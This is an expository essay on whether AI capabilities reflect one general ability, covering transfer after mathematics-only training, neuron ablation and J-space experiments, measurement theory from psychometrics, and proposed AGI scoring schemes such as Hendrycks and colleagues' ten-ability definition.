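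Developers also buy large amounts of specialized training material for particular industries, which would be strange if raising one ability improved everything. Epoch considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but notes that training on such material might still carry over well to other tasks.

Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that tests an unusual skill, with no examples in the training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A high correlation would favor the deep world, because developers can't have paid to improve a skill they never thought about. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell which skills would be unusual for a model. Tests that the leading models do badly on also tend to attract more attention, so the best-known unusual benchmarks will make abilities look more separate than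 they are.

The answer affects what to expect from AI as well as what to call it. In the contingent world, AI could still become better at almost everything, but only as long as developers could afford the data and computing power for each improvement. In the deep world, many of those improvements would come from training on other tasks, at no extra cost. A developer could start to find out which is closer to the truth by training a model only on mathematics and then testing how well it writes code.

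## Whether ability carries over between tasks when AI systems are trained or altered

Training a model on only one subject can help show whether benchmark scores rise together because of one general ability or because developers pay to improve each skill separately. If a model trained only on mathematics also gets better at programming, separate spending on programming can't be the reason. Damaging a model can also help, since disabling a mechanism that many tasks depend on should harm performance on all of them.

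Tasks can share parts without depending on one general ability, so neither kind of experiment is decisive by itself. In Thomson's model, for example, two tests share about half of their elements. Practice that strengthened every element behind one test would raise the other by about half as much, even though the model contains no general ability. Comparing many tasks helps distinguish the two explanations. Raising one general ability should help with every task that depends on it, whichever subject the training used, while strengthening particular parts should help only the tasks that use them.

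Psychologists can't ethically teach children only mathematics or damage a healthy brain to see which abilities fail, so they study people with brain injuries. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions that are active during many difficult tasks, including logic, mathematics and reading computer code. Patients with more damage to these regions do worse on tests of fluid intelligence. Language seems to be separate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites evidence from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, that logical reasoning does not depend on language. But damage from a stroke can extend beyond a single network, and few patients took the tests before their injury.

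### What brain training does for people

Psychologists can ethically train people, and companies sell such training as a way to become generally smarter. That would require far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the ones practiced.

An early study by Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practicing working memory raised fluid intelligence, but later studies failed to reproduce the result, according to *Commercial Brain Training*. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* reports that more than 70 scientists signed an open letter in 2014 saying there was no good evidence for brain training, and that more than 100 others replied two months later that there was plenty. *Brain Training in Children and Adolescents* is more optimistic, citing studies in which memory practice also improved reasoning.

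The pooled results favor the skeptics. *Cognitive Training* combines several meta-analyses and finds no far transfer from any kind of training studied. One trial, *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training*, compared working memory training, training in logic and planning, and no training in 97 healthy people aged 65 or over. The trained participants improved only on the tasks they had practiced.

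*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that strong chess players and good musicians tend to be more intelligent than average, but that there is little evidence that lessons in either make children more intelligent. Instead, more intelligent people are more likely to take up these activities and do well at them. Two abilities can therefore correlate even if practicing one does not improve the other.

These results are hard to explain under mutualism, but they don't refute a causal g. If g depends on something that practice can't change, such as the number of neurons, people would get better at the practiced task and nothing else.

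### Training models on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, trying the problems and receiving a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

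Both copies became much better at mathematics. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the score rose from 13% to 56% with reinforcement learning and to 52% with imitation. Only the copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved on the other tests. Its score on a programming test rose from 30% to 41%, while the imitator's fell to 22%. Its average on four tests of skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, rose from 46% to 53%, while the imitator's fell to 21%.

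The gain in other kinds of reasoning was probably smaller than the average suggests. The reinforcement learning copy's average across four tests rose by 21 points, mostly because its score on ACPBench, a planning test, went from 11% to 65%. But another group tested the same model without this training on ACPBench, and it scored 54%, so much of the jump may come from how the researchers posed or marked the questions. Without ACPBench, the average gain is about 10 points.

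That other group was Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, who trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 of the mathematics problems. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
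| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma 12 tests outside mathematics, not counting two that check whether a model refuses harmful requests. On eight of the 12, one model's score rose after mathematics training and the other's fell. This counts against the idea that mathematics training raises one ability that every task uses. However, Gemma gained only about 2 points on average in mathematics, compared with 12 for Qwen, so it had little improvement to carry over.

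The models trained by imitation provide stronger evidence. In the same study, the copy of Qwen trained this way scored 63% on AIME 2024, compared with 33% from reinforcement learning, but its programming score fell from 29% to 19%. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while becoming worse at programming tests. Some of the losses may be superficial, though. The models trained by imitation scored exactly 0 on a test of spotting false statements, where answering "yes" every time would score higher, so they had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

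### New ability or better use of old ability

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports much wider transfer. Mathematics training raised a model's score on a test of short programs by 24 points, from 58.5%. Training on web questions, almost none of them about programming, raised it by 26 points. Every kind of training tried also improved mathematics, and better formatting doesn't explain all of that improvement. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 27% of answers to about 20%, while fewer than 2% of answers were badly formatted to begin with.

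If the subject of the training hardly matters, the training may have raised a general ability. But the model may already have been able to do these tasks, and practice at reasoning through to an answer may have made it more reliable. A pupil who learns to check each step in mathematics may start doing the same in physics without having learned any physics.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) helps separate these explanations. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gained about 20 points on MATH500 whether it practiced mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, but its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when it practiced them directly. If all four depended mostly on one ability, and mathematics practice had raised it, the logic and puzzle scores should have improved too. More likely, the model had learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text and needed only some practice at using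 it.

Cheng and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers Qwen gave before mathematics training with 16 it gave afterward. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. On one programming question, all 16 answers from before the training compared every pair of positions, but 11 of those from after it used binary search, a faster way to find a place in an ordered list. On this account, training helps with another task if it favors a method that works there, and does harm if it crowds out a method the task needs.

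About 13% of the later answers used a method absent from the original 16. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because the original model might have used one of them once in every 50 tries. With more tries, the original model sometimes catches up. On a single try at AIME 2024 problems, the trained model succeeded about twice as often, 33% to 16%. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the original solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25. (AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of these successes could be luck.) On a planning puzzle that the original rarely solved, the trained model was still ahead at 1,024 tries, 51% to 34%, so training sometimes does more than reduce the number of tries needed.

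Programming practice can also carry over to other computer work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks that it carried out as an agent. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points, even when it ran in software it had not used during training. The largest gain was on projects lasting several hours, where it went from completing one task in 20 to five, but with numbers this small, chance may have played a part. The transfer was useful, but mostly to similar work. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics did little damage to a model's other skills but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

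### Disabling parts of a model

A language model contains many small computing units called neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models. Using pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, they scored each neuron by how much its activity differed between the two versions and how strongly the answer depended on it. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with their activity on the other version of the problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the other tasks.

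| Neurons altered | Average loss on tasks of the same kind | Average loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code) shared many neurons. This overlap resembles the multiple-demand network in people. Reasoning about objects and about other people's feelings used largely separate neurons, which we would not expect if one mechanism did all the reasoning.

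However, the method could easily miss a general mechanism, because it picks out neurons that behave differently when the problem changes slightly. If some neurons kept the model working on the question equally for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, they would score close to zero even if every task needed them. The models also had to answer immediately, so the experiment does not cover long chains of reasoning. The comparison with the brain is tentative too, because neuroscientists have never studied many of the 46 tasks with brain scans.

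*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a part of AI models that different abilities seem to share. Researchers disabled units involved in working out what other people believe in 20 models. In the models they tested further, this had similar effects on understanding implied meaning and on tracking where objects were. Tests of other abilities did not change as consistently. Following a story about someone's mistaken belief may depend partly on remembering what is in which box, which isn't a social skill.

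Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the best candidate for a widely shared reasoning mechanism. Its method finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The researchers call the space of these patterns the J-space. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears partway through, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

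Several operations can use the same pattern. After the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. The method was less reliable across a wider set of categories and questions. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

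They also suppressed the ten most active of these patterns at each point in the text, across many of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and tested the model on fourteen kinds of task. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Its score fell almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. On analogies, translation and summaries, it did worse than a smaller, undamaged model. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when it could write down its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

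These results fit Han and colleagues' findings better than they seem to, because specialized parts can do different kinds of reasoning and still pass intermediate results through a shared channel. Kovacs and Conway proposed that executive processes in people are a similar bottleneck for many specific skills. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold a few dozen concepts at once.

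But a channel that many tasks need is not the same as general ability. A flat battery stops both a car's headlights and its engine, but a better battery wouldn't make the car faster. The J-space also doesn't closely match the general factor in benchmark scores. Krakauer found that the multiple-choice exam MMLU had about as much weight on that factor as the other main benchmarks, but Claude's MMLU score hardly changed when the researchers suppressed the J-space.

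### How much researchers can see

Nobody fully understands how large language models work, so researchers can't rule out a general mechanism they have missed. The J-space method, for example, detects only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, and its inventors think it captures the underlying structure only roughly.

Results may also not hold for other models, as the difference between Qwen and Gemma shows. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in all six of their models, but all six are language models of broadly similar design. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so suppressing the J-space might affect Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 differently.

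Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain fully how those parts produce behavior. Lindsey says that over the past year the team has moved toward work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neither team now mainly aims for the kind of full explanation that could settle whether models have one general mechanism.

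Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems and weak tools. If this is right, experiments like Han and colleagues' should become much more precise, though researchers would still have to decide which collections of neurons count as an ability.

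### Shared parts and common causes

The transfer and damage results fit overlapping abilities better than a single ability used for every task. Some improvements and some kinds of damage spread to many tasks, but how far they spread depends on the training method, the model and the pair of tasks.

Differences between models could still have a common cause. A larger model could have better neurons for language, arithmetic and social reasoning, even if each ability used entirely separate neurons. Differences in size would then produce a strong general factor across models without any general reasoning mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to train models that differ only in size and compare their abilities, because they can't learn why one finished model differs from another by altering it.

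The training experiments also come late in a model's development. Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of text on nearly every subject before its "mathematics-only" practice. If Epoch's deep world is real, much of the general ability might come from that earlier stage, and these experiments would not detect it. A cleaner test would change the original text, for example by removing most of the mathematics, and check whether the model became worse at programming and logic. The result would still be hard to interpret, because mathematical reasoning also appears in ordinary writing about money, cooking and sport.

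None of these results applies directly to people. Cheng and colleagues' models made about 1.6 million attempts at mathematics problems in 200 rounds of training, far more than any volunteer in a brain-training study could complete. The Qwen model also had not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant does, so some of its gains could come from learning how to take a test, which most adults already know. A language model that has separate parts for social and physical reasoning, as people do, may have picked up that division from how people write about the two subjects.

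## Whether many abilities can be put on one scale

Even if people and AI systems have many partly separate abilities, researchers can give each ability a number and combine the numbers into one score. This assumes that abilities come in amounts, as weight does. Joel Michell argues that psychologists have hardly ever checked that assumption, and he doubts that everything that can be ranked is a quantity.

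Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that measurement involves two tasks. The first, the scientific task, is to find out whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity. The second is to build an instrument that estimates how much of it there is. Michell complains that psychologists have gone straight to the second task, and calls measurement without the first "at best speculation and, at worst, a pretence at science". Spearman's theory, for example, already treated general and specific abilities as quantities.

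Part of the blame goes to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Shalizi points out in *Measurement in Psychology* that, by this definition, social security numbers are measurements of people. Michell found 44 books in a university's psychology library that defined measurement. Thirty-nine followed Stevens's pattern, and none gave the definition physicists use, that measuring something means estimating its ratio to a unit.

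### Order and amount

Length has the structure Michell requires. If one rod is longer than another, the difference between them is also a length, and lengths add up to the same total in any order. A three-meter rod is therefore three times as long as a one-meter rod, whatever units we use. Some quantities can't be added so directly. Pouring together two buckets of water at 20°C does not make water at 40°C, and Michell accepts that the evidence for treating temperature as a quantity is entirely indirect. He objects that few psychologists have looked for even indirect evidence that abilities are quantities, not that abilities are invisible.

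We can rank things by some attributes without knowing how much of the attribute each one has. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond) by which ones scratch which. It works well for identifying a stone, but the numbers do not show how much harder one mineral is than another. In laboratory measurements that set talc at 1, apatite (5 on the Mohs scale) is about 48, quartz (7) is 100, corundum (9) is 400 and diamond is about 1,500, so the step from corundum to diamond is larger than all the earlier steps combined.

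Averages of such numbers can mislead. Diamond and talc have an average Mohs number of 5.5, and quartz and apatite average 6, so the second pair seems harder. With the laboratory figures, the first pair averages about 750 and the second 74, which reverses the result even though both scales rank the four minerals in the same order.

IQ scores have a similar problem. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 15. Someone with an IQ of 140 scores higher than about 99.6% of people, and someone with an IQ of 70 scores higher than about 2%. If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead, the same two people would score about 767 and 300. The higher score would then be about 2.6 times the lower one instead of twice it, so neither ratio measures how much more intelligent one person is than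 the other.

It is also uncertain whether equal differences in IQ scores represent equal differences in ability. Test designers usually stretch or squeeze the raw scores to fit a bell curve, which doesn't show that the step from 100 to 110 represents the same increase in ability as the step from 130 to 140.

### How far the psychologists' replies go

The simplest reply to Michell is that test scores are useful even if intelligence is not a quantity. A university that wants the 50 best applicants needs only their order, and IQ correlates with school grades either way. This is a good reason to use the tests, but it does not show that they measure amounts. People also used the Mohs scale successfully without knowing how much harder diamond is than corundum.

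A more ambitious reply comes from item response theory, which models a person's chance of answering each question correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

odds = e^(ability − difficulty)

where e is about 2.72. If Ann is more able than Ben, her odds should be higher than his by the same factor on every question. Suppose that on an easy question Ann has a 90% chance and Ben a 75% chance, so their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. On a harder question, Ben's chance is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Ann's odds should then be 3 to 1, a chance of 75%. If she in fact succeeds 95% of the time, the model is wrong about at least one of the questions.

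*Scientific Measurement*, an article by supporters of the Rasch model, argues that the model tests the assumption Michell accuses psychologists of taking for granted. This is partly right, since adding up correct answers involves no such test. But a good fit between the model and the data would support equal steps in ability, not statements such as "twice as able", because the model has no natural zero. The model also derives the size of the steps from how often people slip up or guess. If everyone always answered the questions below their level correctly and always failed those above it, the data would give only a ranking, even though the test had become more precise.

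Conjoint measurement, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, can test whether an attribute is a quantity using only the order of results. Suppose Ann does better on medium questions than Ben does on easy ones, and Ben does better on hard questions than Cal does on medium ones. If ability and difficulty combine by addition, Ann's lead over Ben is larger than the step from easy to medium, and Ben's lead over Cal is larger than the step from medium to hard. Ann's lead over Cal must then be larger than the step from easy to hard, so she must do better on hard questions than Cal does on easy ones. If she does worse, ability and difficulty do not combine by addition.

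This is more a way of doing what Michell asks than a reply to Michell, who exempts Luce and his colleagues from the criticism and complains that most psychologists ignored their work. The test is hard to use because people's results vary by chance and a few reversals prove little. Defenders of mainstream testing add that scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own, so psychologists shouldn't have to prove that ability is a quantity before they build theories about it. That is reasonable as long as the theories make predictions that could fail. On present evidence, test scores rank people usefully, and sometimes in roughly equal steps, but nobody has shown that the scores are amounts of intelligence.

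### One score from ten abilities

The most developed attempt to score AI against human abilities depends heavily on averages. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Their long list of co-authors includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the successor to Carroll's three layers, and give each of them 10% of the total:

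| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. The tasks include spotting the missing letter in a word, planning a trip around a friend's schedule and recalling what someone said yesterday. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not keep learning from experience as people do.

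Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double, and 50% if the three kinds of memory did. The score also depends on the smaller weights within each ability. The quality of a system's speaking voice counts for 3% of the total, while deduction counts for 2%.

The scale also has a ceiling, which makes sense if the question is whether a system has every ability of an educated adult. A system that proves new theorems gets no more than 10 points for mathematics, so it can't make up for poor memory by being superhuman at algebra. But the ceiling is fairly high. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, so an ordinary graduate who had forgotten calculus would fall short.

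The ceiling does not stop a strength from hiding a weakness. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root: the square root for two scores, the tenth root for ten. These rules give very different results for uneven profiles:

| Two ability scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
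| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the arithmetic mean can make a system look general when it completely lacks an essential ability. Fourati recalculated the first-version scores using a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight than the geometric mean does. Averaged over that range, GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

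The objection is fair, but the figure of 24% is not very reliable. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced the zero with 0.0001%, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement of 1% would give a geometric mean of 39% and a final result of about 36%, while one a million times smaller than Fourati's would give a geometric mean of only 4%. Nobody could tell these three levels of memory apart in a test.

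Fourati argues that 24% is a better summary because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. But two tests can give similar percentages without measuring the same thing. The ARC-AGI-2 score depends on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles, and easier puzzles would have made 58% look like the better match.

The best rule depends on whether one ability can make up for the lack of another. On a quiz team, a history expert can make up for a teammate who knows nothing about sport, but a good engine can't make up for a car's missing wheels. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to think AI is more like the car. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. A simple average fits poorly with this view, and they recommend reporting all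 ten scores along with the total.

In August 2026, a year after OpenAI released GPT-5, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the project still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No scores for 2026 models seem to be public. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5. These figures show progress, but we can't convert them into AGI scores. They also don't show that Claude Fable 5 is 8% more capable than GPT-5, because the index's zero point is a convention, like that of the Celsius scale.

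### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Comparing people with machines also requires assuming that a test's questions measure the same attribute in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI needs its own tests, describes it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups.

Suppose that a person's expected score on a test is 20 + 10 × ability, but a machine's is 50 + 10 × ability, because the machine saw many of the questions in training. A score of 70 then indicates an ability of 5 in a person but only 2 in a machine. The test could still compare machines fairly with one another if they all had the same advantage. If the machine's score were 70 whatever its ability, the score couldn't be used to measure that ability. Researchers can check for such differences by fitting the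 equation to each group separately. *Position* did this for a personality test and found that the test did not work the same way for language models as for people.

When a model scores well but has little ability, a common reason is that it was trained on the test questions. Kearns adds that rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can greatly alter a model's results, though a person who can work out how many apples Alice has can usually do the same for Omar. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones.

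Machines can also pass a test by different means than people use. Repeating digits tests working memory in people, but a language model can look back at the digits in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar substitution for long-term memory, in which developers give a model a huge amount of text to consult because the model can't permanently learn what the text contains. They regard this as a workaround that hides the missing ability. The user may not care during a task that takes an hour, but the difference matters more over weeks of work, because the text keeps growing and takes more computation to process.

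In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology and compared both their scores and their mistakes with data from people. In one of these, the n-back task, the test-taker watches a sequence and responds when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Some wrong items are lures, which match an item close to that position. The models' mistakes partly resembled people's. Like people, the models responded to lures more often than to control items, but they also responded to ordinary wrong items far more often than people did.

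When a task required a bet on each answer, most models always bet the same amount, including some that answered accurately. Larger models were not consistently more like people. Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the mental abilities they are supposed to involve, and these groups predicted no better than random groups of the same size. A list of human abilities may therefore be the wrong way to divide up machine abilities. But with only 13 tasks, the study could easily have missed a weak pattern.

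School tests have also given mixed results. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with pupils in three subjects and found none humanlike enough to replace pupils in trials of new questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten models made the 1,031 questions of a Brazilian national test look easier than they are for people. Models can often put questions in roughly the right order of difficulty, but their accuracy varies widely between subjects. A model could therefore get the same total score as a pupil for quite different reasons.

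### Profiles of abilities and demands

One way to avoid choosing an average is to report each ability separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing AI systems on unpublished tasks for each ability, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and reporting where each system falls among those adults. Shane Legg, whose universal intelligence formula was designed to leave people out of the definition, is a co-author.

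Each ability can be reported as a rank, such as "better than 80% of adults", which does not require the ability to be a quantity. Keeping the tasks unpublished also makes it less likely that an AI system saw them in training. However, ranks can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample, and comparing it with people still requires the test to work the same way for both.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start by rating the questions. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, most running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because a familiar question is easier and a long one leaves more room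 for slips. For example, ten simple additions in a row are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic.

In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

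A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B's ability was 4.3. Its average accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%, but would fall below 40% if someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones. The ability score would not change, because it depends on how often the model succeeds at each level, not on how many questions the test has at each level. Unlike the general factor in AI, it also does not depend on which other models took the test. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the researchers chose the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from the scores.

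Zhou and colleagues also intend level 6 to mean twice as much demand as level 3, a claim to which Michell's objection applies. Under their rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can solve a question at each level as at the level below. Doubling the level from 1 to 2 therefore divides the number of people who can solve a question by about 10, while doubling it from 3 to 6 divides that number by about 1,000. A level also depends on how many people have studied the subject. If every school taught organic chemistry, far more people could answer the same question about it. The scales put questions in a useful order, but Zhou and colleagues have not shown that they are ratio scales.

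Fortunately, predictions don't require ratios. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They compared it with a version of Llama trained to make the same prediction from the question's text, and with a program that used numerical summaries of the words. The figures below are the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1:

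| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predicted no better than Llama on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on questions from new sources. This is good evidence that the scales capture something about why questions are hard. An average benchmark score would do no better than 0.5, because it gives the same forecast for every question. The results don't show that all 18 scales are needed, since predictions from just six were nearly as good.

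The method did worse with reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One reason is that o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few were hard enough to show where it would fail. All 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and without harder questions the predictions would probably be worse for newer, stronger models. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second set of scales that runs from 5 to 10.

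Profiles can also settle some arguments that a single score can't. According to *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026), which describes work published in *Nature*, people reached opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason because their tests demanded very different levels of reasoning. A model with a reasoning ability of 4 would usually pass a test at level 2 and fail one at level 6.

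Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single ranking still stands, because a profile doesn't show whether a model that is better at logic is more intelligent than one that is better at understanding people. But someone choosing a model for a job may not need to know. They can rate what the job demands and look for a model whose abilities are high enough, much as an employer hiring a translator checks how well applicants know the languages.

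## Whether AI systems could work out a definition themselves

Someone who wants a definition of intelligence could ask a capable AI system to write one. In the most ambitious version of this idea, the system would read every published definition, a century of human test scores and the benchmark results of thousands of models. It would then propose a definition, answer objections and revise it. No psychologist has time to read that much material, and an AI system could also run experiments on copies of itself.

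Mastroianni thinks AI can't solve this kind of problem. In his Experimental History essay on well-defined and poorly defined problems, he predicts that AI will eventually beat people at every well-defined problem, but calls it "hopeless" at poorly defined ones. An AI system needs data to learn from, he argues, and whoever picks the data has to define the problem first. He imagines an AI in ancient Greece that has learned everything people knew at the time. Asked how to land on the moon, it would reply that nobody can, because the moon is a god. Getting it to realize that the moon is a big rock is the poorly defined part, and he doesn't expect AI to manage that soon.

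When AI seems to solve a poorly defined problem, Mastroianni considers it a trick. He argues that GPT-3 doesn't write movie scripts because it only predicts the next word, which is a well-defined task. But this describes how developers trained the model, not what it can do as a result. Natural selection also follows a simple rule, favoring animals that leave more descendants, and it produced people who think about poorly defined problems such as which career to choose. It is more useful to look at what AI systems have done.

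### Proofs and freelance jobs

Recent evidence supports the first half of the prediction. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

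Nobody could have written instructions for finding this proof, but everyone agreed on what the hypothesis stated and how to tell whether a proof was correct. There is no such agreement on what a definition of intelligence should state or how to tell whether it is correct.

Mathematics can also require new concepts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards this as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though he adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. Combining existing ideas might be enough to produce a good definition of intelligence, since the literature contains many that nobody has managed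 to combine.

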